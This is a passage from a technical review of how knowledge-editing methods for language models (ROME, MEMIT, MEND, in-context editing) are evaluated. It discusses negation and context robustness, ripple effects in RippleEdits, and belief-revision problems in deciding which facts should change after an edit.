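The first three rows correspond to efficacy, paraphrase generalization and specificity. COUNTERFACT's generation prompts also name the subject, but a model that constantly mentioned English could score well on consistency.

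Hase and colleagues tested the case in the fourth row with facts about people from Wikidata. For example, after changing the model's answer about an award that the chemist Mary Good had received, they checked whether its answer about where she studied stayed the same. With SLAG, 63.5 per cent of the model's answers to randomly chosen questions stayed the same, compared with only 47.9 per cent of its answers about another fact concerning the same person. SGD showed a similar gap, at 58.6 and 41.5 per cent. The edits therefore affected answers about the person in general, as well as the relation they were meant to change. We would expect this if an edit attaches partly to the person's name, although the results don't show how often the wrong answer was the new answer introduced by the edit.

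So the paraphrase objection does not hold for this kind of link. A high paraphrase score shows only that the method has done more than store a sentence.

### Is the edit at fault, or the model's reasoning?

An edited model may also fail to use a new fact because it reasons poorly with any fact. Before any editing, RoBERTa-base was right about only 85.6 per cent of the statements that followed from facts it had already got right. The best result after editing was about ten points lower, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the edited facts were ones the model had originally got wrong, and it may have had less information about those subjects to begin with.

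A better control is to give the unedited model the same information in its prompt. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, using entities absent from the models' training data. They took a one-sentence definition, such as a description of *Dracula* as a television horror drama series, and either edited it into the weights or put it before the question. Then they tested whether the model could draw conclusions from it.

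The study used two main datasets. Entity Inferences has 170 hand-written items on television shows, natural disasters and invented people. In one item, the model must complete "Dracula makes me feel" from a list of options, and the right choice is "scared". ECBD (Entity Cloze By Date) has 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia with a few words removed. ECBD-easy is a set of 152 such sentences in which the missing words also appear in the definition.

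On the Wikipedia sentences they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point. Lower is better. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Treatment | Entity Inferences (accuracy) | ECBD (perplexity) | ECBD-easy (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 42.8 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 62.9 | 39.4 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 54.3 | not reported | not reported |
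| Definition in the prompt | 64.1 | 26.6 | 3.5 |
| Definition of something else in the prompt | 26.5 | 56.3 | 37.1 |

On ECBD, putting the definition in the prompt lowers perplexity by 16.2, whereas fine-tuning on the same sentence lowers it by only 3.4. The model can therefore use the information much better from the prompt than after fine-tuning. The last row shows that the benefit comes from the right definition, not from a longer prompt. On GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, MEND worsened ECBD perplexity from 38.8 to 48.6. When Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo for longer, its ECBD perplexity also rose.

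The paper does not report ROME's results on the Wikipedia sentences because the method requires a subject, a relation and an object, and a general definition doesn't fit that form. Forcing the definitions into it raised perplexity above 100.

The results on Entity Inferences are better. Fine-tuning comes within about a point of putting the definition in the prompt, although it lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects from 32.9 to 24.1 per cent. Some of this success is probably repetition, since the definition contains the right answer for 92 of the 170 items. When Onoe and colleagues separated items for GPT-Neo by whether the definition contained the answer, fine-tuning helped on average where it did. Where it did not, the results were mixed on Entity Inferences, and most items on ECBD hardly changed.

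On ECBD, the prompt's benefit depended on whether the answer appeared in the definition, even more than the edits' benefit did, so part of the prompt's advantage must come from copying. The experiment shows that the models could get more out of the information through the prompt than through the edits, but not how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

The objection is therefore partly right. A wrong conclusion after an edit does not by itself show that the edit was shallow. A good test needs a baseline, either the same fact given in the prompt or a comparable fact from the model's original training. MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, has the same problem, because an unedited model can also fail to chain two facts it knows.

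### The negation test

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the EVK-Bench group) ran the most direct test of whether edits merely link a prompt to the edit target. They added "not" to the prompts and checked whether the edited model still gave that target.

They used nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four datasets they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also negated the edits themselves, for example by editing a model with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English". This gives four combinations of edit and question. The table shows how often Llama gave the exact edit target after editing with MEMIT, in per cent:

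| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFACT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

In the second and fourth columns of figures, the edit target is the wrong answer, so a low number is good. On COUNTERFACT, the model gives the target for 69.4 per cent of negated prompts. The other eight methods give it for 67 to 77 per cent with Llama and 52 to 75 per cent with Qwen. In the last column, an edit denying that Darrieux's mother tongue is English usually makes the model say that it is English.

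The negation results are good evidence that a model can pass the efficacy test even when the edit hasn't captured the meaning of the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues compare the edits to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces the desired output, so both may exploit a shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but the negation results don't establish that the same thing happens inside an edited model. They also cover only one family of methods, which doesn't include fine-tuning or in-context editing.

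#### The exception

Results on Wiki-Counterfact, a set of false facts based on Wikidata, contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. After editing with MEMIT, the model wrongly gives the target on only 6.2 per cent of negated prompts. Across the nine methods, the rate is 4 to 8 per cent with Llama and 2 to 15 per cent with Qwen. These rates are lower than on the other datasets, although Liu and colleagues describe wrong answers as usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact.

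Two other results make the exception less reassuring. First, 43.6 per cent of the negated edits on Wiki-Counterfact still led the model to assert what the edit had denied. Second, COUNTERFACT compares the probabilities of the edit target and the old object. On negated prompts, the old object should be more probable, since the edit implies that Darrieux's mother tongue is not French. But after MEMIT edits on Wiki-Counterfact, the target was more probable 80.3 per cent of the time. The link may therefore be present but too weak to determine the model's answer. Alternatively, both words may be very unlikely after "not", in which case the comparison means little.

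#### What the unedited model would do

Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models complete the negated prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to editing. An unedited Llama might well complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", because French is strongly associated with her. If it did this for 60 per cent of true facts, then 69.4 per cent for edited ones would suggest that edits behave much like ordinary knowledge, but if it did so for only 10 per cent, the edits would be clearly worse.

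Some of the supposed failures could be true statements about the old fact. If the model still represents Darrieux as a native speaker of French, "English" is a correct way to finish the negated sentence. This probably explains few of the failures, since many other languages would also fit and the same edits nearly always succeed on the ordinary prompt, but a baseline would settle the question.

The number of edits is another possible confound. Earlier experiments showed that edits damage a model as they accumulate, and a damaged model may repeat an edit target whenever the subject's name appears. The high efficacy shows that the models in this test still worked in at least one respect. Liu and colleagues also improved the older methods by protecting earlier edits while making new ones, which probably reduced the damage. They did not test models with a single edit, but CounterFact+ did, and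 it found that one ROME edit was enough to make a model give the new object in response to prompts about other subjects once the text had mentioned the edited one. Batch editing is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but repeating the negation test after each of 2,000 separate edits would show how much it contributes.

### Asking whether the new fact is true

Liu and colleagues also turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the edited model whether it was true or false. The correct answer is "true" rather than "English", so associating the name with "English" doesn't help the model answer.

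After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B had an efficacy of 93.4 per cent on COUNTERFACT, but its accuracy was only 37.3 per cent when it had to confirm the new facts in a form that the edits never used. The drop was smaller on Llama-3-8B, from 98.2 to 64.6 per cent. AlphaEdit had the highest accuracy on Llama-3-8B, at 76.5 per cent, so an edited model can sometimes confirm a new fact in an unfamiliar form.

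The change of format may explain part of the drop. The prompt includes an instruction to act as a strict fact-checker and answer with one word, whereas the edits used plain sentences. When Yang and colleagues added a short instruction to QAEdit questions, MEMIT's score under teacher forcing fell by about six points. A longer and stricter instruction could lower the score more, but it seems unlikely to explain a 56-point drop on its own.

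The way Liu and colleagues selected the statements also lowers the accuracy. They removed those that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, which is sensible because the edit didn't produce those correct answers. But they kept those whose label changed from "true" to "false". Suppose the unedited model labels 20 of 100 statements true. After the edits, it still labels 15 of these true, along with 40 of the other 80, so it is right about 55 of the 100. Removing the 15 leaves 40 correct answers out of 85, or 47 per cent. Liu and colleagues don't report how many statements fell into each group, so we can't work out the size of this effect.

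The test can also overstate a model's ability, because the right answer is always "true" and a model that called every statement true would get a perfect score. This makes the EMMET method's result on MQuAKE with Qwen look suspicious. Its efficacy was only 38.2 per cent but its accuracy was 74.1 per cent, while the other eight methods had accuracies between 12 and 17 per cent. Liu and colleagues rightly criticise older benchmarks for having no cases where the edit target is the wrong answer, but their own test needs a matching set of false statements, for instance that Darrieux's mother tongue is still French.

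### Edits that give way when the context changes

A model should also retain a new fact when the surrounding text changes. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe an edited model that correctly names the new US president but goes back to Joe Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt. They call this superficial editing and test for it by putting one of three things before the prompt: a question like this one, the old answer repeated several times, or a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article.

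Xie and colleagues tested ROME with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their version of COUNTERFACT. Efficacy was 100 per cent, but the model went back to the old answer in 38 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the added text. The test set contained only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer. The experiment therefore shows that such cases exist and lets researchers study them, but it does not estimate how often edits fail in general.

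Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the later layers, components that copy information from earlier words to the current position. Some of these heads still carried the old answer after the edit. When the researchers removed the directions most responsible for this from the heads' output matrices, the average probability of the old answer fell from 61.4 to 52.8 per cent in models edited with ROME, and that of the new answer rose from 16.1 to 20.5 per cent. The change is modest, but it suggests that the edit had added a new answer while leaving the old one available elsewhere in the network.

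*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* tests a less selective sample. Its benchmark, CHED, adds a sentence before COUNTERFACT's edit prompts. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might be "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." An edit succeeds if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new object but not the old one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 90.9 per cent without an added sentence and 46.4 per cent after a sentence that named the old object.

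A sentence with only a related word, such as the name of another basketball player, had a smaller effect. If the word was related to the old object, success fell to 72.7 per cent. The paper also tested random sentences to check whether the extra text alone explained the effect, this time looking at only the next ten tokens. MEMIT scored 92.4 per cent after a random sentence and 86.5 per cent after one with a related word. The gap was wider when the sentence came from the user in a chat, where the scores were 87.4 and 73.9 per cent respectively.

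The paper's figures for the unedited Llama suggest that ordinary facts are fragile too, not just edited ones. Without an added sentence, the unedited model gave the false edit target and avoided the true object in only 1.3 per cent of cases. After a sentence that merely mentioned the edit target, it did so in 40.1 per cent. That is a rise of about 39 points, compared with the 44.5 points that MEMIT lost. The two measures aren't exact opposites, since an edited model can also fail by naming both objects, but they are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that editing is the main problem.

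A model that gives the old answer may also be responding reasonably to the added text, such as a description of Jordan's talent for basketball. Context tests therefore measure how well an edit holds up against competing information, which matters to anyone who deploys the model. They are less direct evidence of rote recall than the negation test, where the added word changes the right answer without suggesting a competing one.

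How well an edit holds up also depends on the method. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another locate-then-edit method, reports average success rates on CHED of 74.5 per cent for MEMIT, 91.0 for AlphaEdit and 93.7 for its own method. These results are not directly comparable with those in the original CHED paper, where MEMIT scores 46.4 after a sentence that names the old object, compared with 73.6 in *SUIT*.

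## Which other facts should change after an edit?

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. Cohen and colleagues call these other changes the ripple effect of an edit and built the benchmark RippleEdits to test for them. They treat a model's knowledge as a graph $\mathcal{K}$, a set of triples that link subjects to objects. If an edit δ replaces (s, r, o) with (s, r, o*), its ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the model has to add, change or delete so that $\mathcal{K}$ fits the world after the edit.

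The severity of an edit is the number of triples in this set, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country the Colosseum is in, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts.

### Six tests for a new sibling

Nobody could list every consequence of an edit, so RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object in the graph. Its main example adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings:

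| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession is now among them |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now among them |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
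| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Logical generalization covers rules that relations obey. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is also Carminowe's sibling. "Location" is transitive, so a building in a city is also in that city's country.

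The two compositionality tests chain the edited fact to another fact. Compositionality I continues from the new object, in this case to Carminowe's profession. Compositionality II starts from a different subject and reaches Prince on the way. The question mentions only the founder of Paisley Park Records, so the model has to identify him as Prince before it can use the edit. If r∘r′ means relation r followed by relation r′, the two inferences are

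$$(o^*, r', z^*) \Rightarrow (s,\, r \circ r',\, z^*), \qquad (s', r', s) \Rightarrow (s',\, r' \circ r,\, o^*)$$

Subject aliasing repeats the edited question with another name for Prince. Preservation and relation specificity test whether the edit leaves alone the facts that should stay the same. Relation specificity tests a different relation for the same subject, which COUNTERFACT's main scores do not measure.

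### Facts and rules from Wikidata

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata. The 2,000 recent facts are entries that changed within 250 days after July 2022, and the edit inserts them as they are. The 1,000 random facts concern subjects at ten levels of popularity. The 1,000 popular facts concern subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. For random and popular facts, the edit inserts a false object taken from another triple with the same relation, such as Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina as the spouse of Bill Gates.

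These three sets total 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. The number of edits released may be between the two, since Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) split 4,686 edits into training and test sets in *PropMEND*.

RippleEdits uses 54 relations. For each one, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working out the new answer. If an edit changes a person's mother, for example, the person's siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. The questions for relation specificity come from relations that are not on the list. These lists and rules therefore mostly determine which facts the benchmark expects to change after an edit.

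Each edit has between 19 and 27 questions on average. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions and found that 98.5 per cent were grammatical and that all of them had a subject and object of the right type for the relation, unlike "The capital of Hilary Clinton is". The check does not establish that the expected answers follow from the edits.

The evaluation excludes every edit after which the model fails to give the new object when asked for it directly. It also excludes every question that the model got wrong before the edit. This addresses an objection to earlier tests, that a model may fail to draw a conclusion because it never knew the other facts involved. For instance, a question about a person's new siblings is included only if the model can name the new mother's children.

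However, the filter makes comparisons less exact. It leaves only 29 per cent of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL, but 94 per cent of those about popular facts for GPT-3. Each editor is also tested on a different set of questions, because editors succeed on different edits.

### What the weight editors get right

The model writes up to 20 tokens, and an answer counts as correct if an accepted name for the right object appears anywhere in them. These are some of the results on popular facts, in per cent. The abbreviations stand for the six criteria in the order above, and "prompt" means in-context editing:

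| Model | Editor | LG | CI | CII | SA | PV | RS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 6.7 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 100 | 100 | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21 | 98.6 | 99 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 36.4 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.8 | 59.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | Prompt | 37.5 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 100 | 100 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 49.4 |
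| LLaMA-7B | Prompt | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3 | Prompt | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 77.7 |

Cohen and colleagues report average scores of 38 to 66 per cent for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, though their tables also list 71.4 for ROME with GPT-NeoX on recent facts. These averages overstate the editors' performance because aliasing is easy, with scores of at least 86.8 per cent for every model, editor and set of facts. On popular facts, preservation is nearly perfect too. Without these two criteria, ROME's average on LLaMA drops from 49 to 24 per cent, while in-context editing's drops only from 81 to 72.

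Logical generalization depends heavily on which facts the editor changes. With GPT-J, ROME scores 53.8 per cent on random facts but only 5.5 per cent on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the severity of the edits could explain this, since a popular subject appears in an average of 115 Wikidata triples and a random one in 13. Alternatively, the model may know the old facts about famous people better, which would make them harder to displace.

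Preservation shows the opposite pattern. The weight editors score only 10 to 31 per cent on random facts, compared with almost 100 on popular facts. The questions have the form "The award received by X which is not Y is", where Y is the new object. The models' trouble with negation may contribute to the low scores but can't fully explain them, because the questions about popular facts have the same form. There is only about one preservation question for every two edits, even before the filter, so these scores may depend on relatively few answers.

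On GPT-2 XL, averaged over all three sets of facts, MEND scores higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1 against 26.5 per cent) but much lower on Compositionality I (17.0 against 37.9 per cent). ROME's scores rise with model size.

Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *SUIT* reports results for AlphaEdit and two other editors on 100 popular facts. AlphaEdit scored 21.0 per cent on logical generalization, 48.2 on Compositionality I, 0 on Compositionality II, 100 on both aliasing and preservation, and 59.7 on relation specificity. Its average of 55 is well within the range Cohen and colleagues found for older editors.

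The comparison with MEMIT in the same experiment is harder to interpret. MEMIT scored 13.1 per cent on aliasing, whereas Cohen and colleagues never measured its aliasing score below 88. A filter that kept only successful MEMIT edits should have produced a much higher score. All three editors scored 0 on Compositionality II, which could mean that they all failed or that very few questions remained.

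### In-context editing and its limits

In-context editing, which used a prompt that began with "Imagine that", had the best overall results in the original experiments. Over the three sets of facts, it beat ROME by about 12 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 on LLaMA.

The advantage depends on the model. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on RippleEdits the same kind of prompt scored 82.0 per cent with Vicuna-7B, compared with 68.7 for ROME. With the older GPT-J, it scored only 26.1 per cent, compared with 48.4 for ROME. Cohen and colleagues had left GPT-J out of their in-context test because at most 20 per cent of the edits in each set were usable.

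Zhao and colleagues also added five worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. This raised the score to 89.8 per cent on Vicuna and to 47.5 per cent on GPT-J, which was still slightly below ROME's score. Adding only "Think step by step" gave 43.2 per cent on Vicuna, far worse than stating the fact and asking the question. The ROME and MEMIT figures for GPT-J are identical to those that Cohen and colleagues published, so Zhao and colleagues may have copied them. If so, the editing methods may not have been tested on the same questions as the prompts.

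GPT-3 does worse than the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization, partly because it often gives no answer. In a sample of 100 of these questions, it output something like "unknown" 49 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for LLaMA.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers for each of six combinations of model and editor. The model gave the old answer in only 10 to 32 per cent of cases, declined to answer in 27 to 71 per cent, and gave another wrong object or unrelated text in 18 to 42 per cent. They conclude that most failures are erroneous changes rather than missing ones, but they count declining to answer as an erroneous change. After ROME edits to LLaMA, for example, the model declined to answer in 45 per cent of the failures and gave other wrong answers in 34.5 per cent. Declining to answer is less harmful than inventing something, and after some false edits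 it is arguably the right response.

### When the edit already contains the answer

The answer to many of the questions is already in the edit. For aliasing and Compositionality II questions, the answer is always the new object. For a symmetric relation such as "sibling", it is the subject of the edit. A model can get many of these right by repeating part of the edit whenever a question seems related to it.

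Liu and colleagues therefore separated questions whose answer appears word for word in the edit from those whose answer does not. In their test set, 1,373 of the 2,959 questions that should reflect the edit were of the easier kind. They edited a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained to give short answers, and another language model judged the results:

| Treatment | Answer in the edit | Answer not in the edit |
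|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| Further training on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

MEND and further training improve results a lot when the model can copy the answer, but not at all when it can't. An overall score would make both methods look fairly good at spreading a change through the model's knowledge.

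The low scores in the last column also reflect which facts this small model can recall. Liu and colleagues did not use the original filter because they wanted to test every editor on the same questions. But if the model cannot recall who Keir Starmer's siblings are, it cannot name the siblings of the British prime minister, however well it has learned that Starmer holds the office. A fixed set of questions whose other facts all the tested models can recall would avoid this problem and still test every editor on the same questions.

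PropMEND, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, is a version of MEND with a different training goal. MEND's training rewards correct answers to paraphrases of the edit, whereas PropMEND's rewards correct answers to P questions about its consequences. The training loss for these questions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $\tilde{W}$ stands for the edited weights, $q_i$ for a question and $a_i$ for its answer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* found no detectable benefit from training an editor on entailed statements. PropMEND more than doubles the unedited model's score on questions that it can't answer by copying, but only matches putting the fact in the prompt. It was also trained on 3,686 edits from the same benchmark.

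### Portability

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) call much the same property "portability", the ability to carry an edit over to related content. One of their tests reverses the relation and asks about the new object. Another, the one-hop test, asks a question that combines the edited fact with one further fact.

The one-hop results were better than expected, with ROME, MEMIT and the in-context method IKE all above 50 per cent. In the reversed test, IKE scored over 90 per cent on both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but the other methods mostly changed the model's answers about the subject and not its answers about the object. SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory, had done very well on the older metrics but stayed below 20 per cent on every portability test.

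The in-context advantage appears again in later work. *InComeS* (2025) finds that fine-tuning and ROME have high edit success but score lower on portability than methods that rely on the prompt. It suggests that an editor can reach high edit success by overfitting, which makes the edit target far too probable. On HalluEditBench, where the edits correct real mistakes, Huang and colleagues find that most editors lowered the models' scores on questions that need more than one fact, and that in-context editing raised them only marginally.

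Portability scores from different papers may not measure the same thing. *EAMET* (2025), for example, uses a single portability score for three types of question: those with an alias, those that require reasoning and those about logically related facts. Aliases were by far the easiest of these in RippleEdits, so such an average could rise without any improvement in reasoning. Reporting the three separately would be more useful.

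### Rules that a program finds

Hand-written rules are slow to make and cover only the relations somebody has thought of. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) try to automate the work. They take questions from two editing benchmarks, MLaKE and MQuAKE, and use DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, to look up the people and things those questions mention. The program AMIE3 then searches the resulting triples for patterns, and a language model turns those patterns into new questions.

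Their main example changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from the United Kingdom to Australia. It uses the rule

$$\text{spouse}(X,Y) \wedge \text{citizenship}(X,Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y,Z)$$

and expects the edited model to say that her husband is Australian too. But this rule is only a regularity. Plenty of couples have different nationalities, and correcting a record about Hobson would not change her husband's passport. A model that still calls him British may well be reasoning better than the test.

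Some other rules have even less to do with the questions. Under one rule, if two entries share a thumbnail image, one is the main topic of the other. The language model used this rule to write a question about Carl Sagan's occupation, with the answer "author".

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested ROME, constrained fine-tuning and Knowledge Neurons on versions of GPT-2. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer. Constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 large had the largest gap, scoring 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the related ones. They conclude that these methods often fail to add the facts that follow from an edit.

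The other results make it doubtful that the questions measure this. Knowledge Neurons scored 1.3 on the edited facts from MLaKE but 14.3 on the related ones, and 4.7 and 18.5 on those from MQuAKE. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalizes well, but a failed edit can't have changed the related facts. As they describe the procedure, the expected answers come from DBpedia triples, which would often still contain the old facts. An editor that leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact would then score well. Scores for the unedited models would help settle this, but the paper does not report any.

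Even the scores on the edited facts are low. ROME gets between 10 and 16 on MLaKE, although its efficacy on GPT-2 XL is close to 100 in the older tests, so the scoring or the edits themselves may have been at fault. Mining rules could still be a good way to find candidate consequences, if someone checks which rules hold without exception.

### Must Messi move house?

RippleEdits raises a milder form of the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues say that if the footballer Lionel Messi changes team, his league and country of residence might change too. His team determines his league, but it only makes a particular country of residence likely. Players usually live near their club, though some live across a border or leave their family behind for a season. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong has to treat the new residence as either required or forbidden, and neither is correct.

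Even in the Prince example, it is unclear whether Prince's mother should change when an edit gives him a sibling, Carminowe. The paper says she should stay the same, as an illustration of relation specificity. But it also illustrates its rules with one that says siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's as well. Both can hold only if Prince and Carminowe already have the same mother, and half-siblings may not.

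*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that such cases are common and that the field lacks a standard for what an edited model should output. The paper treats editing as a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs in response to new information. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on an answer.

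It can be hard to say which other facts should change because an edit can fit many possible worlds. Suppose someone tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, so it is unclear how probable the model should consider it that Obama is American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to ours, but often nobody can say which one that is. Ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in any of several places, with little reason to prefer one.

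The consequences of an edit are hardest to work out when the falsehood is large. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. It is unclear, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts would then have brought back cheese and told the public that it was rock. Testers would like to use such edits to see whether a method can change a model's most basic beliefs.

Most edits also come without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that someone has moved the tower, or that it was always in London and the model was wrong. Old photographs of it in Seattle would be genuine under the first reading but would have to show something else under the second.

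This ambiguity matters when comparing editors, because "Imagine that" instructs the model to suppose the new fact is true and reason from it, while a weight edit includes no such instruction. Cohen and colleagues chose the phrase because a false fact can contradict what the model has already learned. Part of the advantage of in-context editing may therefore come from the clearer instruction rather than from having the fact in the prompt.

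The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a green apple can count as evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects there are, so two rational people who disagree about that number will draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, a model that believes Messi commutes by plane has a good reason to keep its belief about where he lives. A tester would have to check for such beliefs before marking the model's answer wrong.

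Asking people to label the consequences of an edit does not remove the difficulty. Few annotators would know, for example, how likely a newly discovered vertebrate species is to be venomous. Experts could reasonably disagree, and an average of their answers might represent nobody's view. Even simple benchmark facts can lack a single right answer. COUNTERFACT's expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", but a web search by Hase and colleagues listed 13 professions.

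These objections are strong against marking every supposed consequence right or wrong, but weaker against tests of aliases, symmetric relations and definitions. For example, if Prince gains a sibling, that sibling has Prince as a sibling, however one imagines the change happening. Hase and colleagues do not show that mistakes in the benchmark explain editing methods' failures on such questions.

### An ideal reasoner in a small world

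To obtain a standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right degree of belief. They took names and relations from Wikidata and decided which properties depend on which. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied, and citizenship depends on place of birth. They then generated a 204-million-token corpus containing 100,000 true facts and some false statements. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on it from scratch, and the model memorised more than 90 per cent of the facts.

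They compared this model with a Bayesian one, which calculates probabilities by counting sentences in the same corpus. If $n_o$ is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, then

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

An edit counts as 1,000 extra sentences, or as the smallest number that raises the new object's probability to at least 95 per cent. For a property $r_d$ that depends on another property $r_u$, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values of $r_u$:

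$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Suppose an edit should leave a 95 per cent chance that Arthur Green studied at a school of architecture and a 5 per cent chance that he studied law elsewhere. If 70 per cent of the architecture school's students become architects and 2 per cent of the other school's do, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 67 per cent. The edited language model should assign "architect" a probability close to this. A model that assigns it 100 per cent is wrong, but an ordinary benchmark would miss the error.

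Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA on 5,000 test cases. The accuracy below is the share of cases in which its answer agreed with the Bayesian model's most probable one:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, all edits | 96 | 100 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject, all edits | 93 | 76 |
| The edited fact, where the dependent answer should change | 90 | 100 |
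| The dependent fact, where its answer should change | 97 | 1 |

The model always learned the edited fact itself, but when a dependent answer should have changed, it gave the right new answer only 1 per cent of the time. The average error in its probabilities for these dependent facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Accuracy on dependent facts over all edits is still 76 per cent, mainly because most edits don't require a new answer. A benchmark that mixed the two cases would hide the almost complete failure on answers that should change.

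One edit changed the place where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. By the Bayesian calculation, her most likely occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's prediction did not change to match. The edit also did not carry over to the statement that the edited sentence "is true". The model's probabilities for sentences with "and", "or" and "not" broke the laws of probability by about as much before the edits as after them, so editing can't have caused those errors.

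The Coates example also shows how much the standard depends on the world it assumes. In the second formula, her occupation depends only on where she studied, and sentences that name her own occupation get no extra weight. This is right in the synthetic world because Hase and colleagues generated it that way. In the real world, the edited model's answer would be the sensible one, because someone who had read many times that Coates was a Hollywood producer would not conclude that she was a politician on learning that she had gone to a different university.

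Another possible explanation for the 1 per cent is that the language model memorised each person's occupation without learning that it depends on education, and so had no general rule to apply after the edit. Hase and colleagues could have tested this by training the model on new people whose university the corpus mentions but whose occupation it doesn't, then asking for the occupation. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better and that other Bayesian models would set a different standard. They also tried only one editing method. Their experiment is more convincing as a demonstration that testers can measure degrees of belief than as evidence about large models.

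### What a benchmark can test fairly

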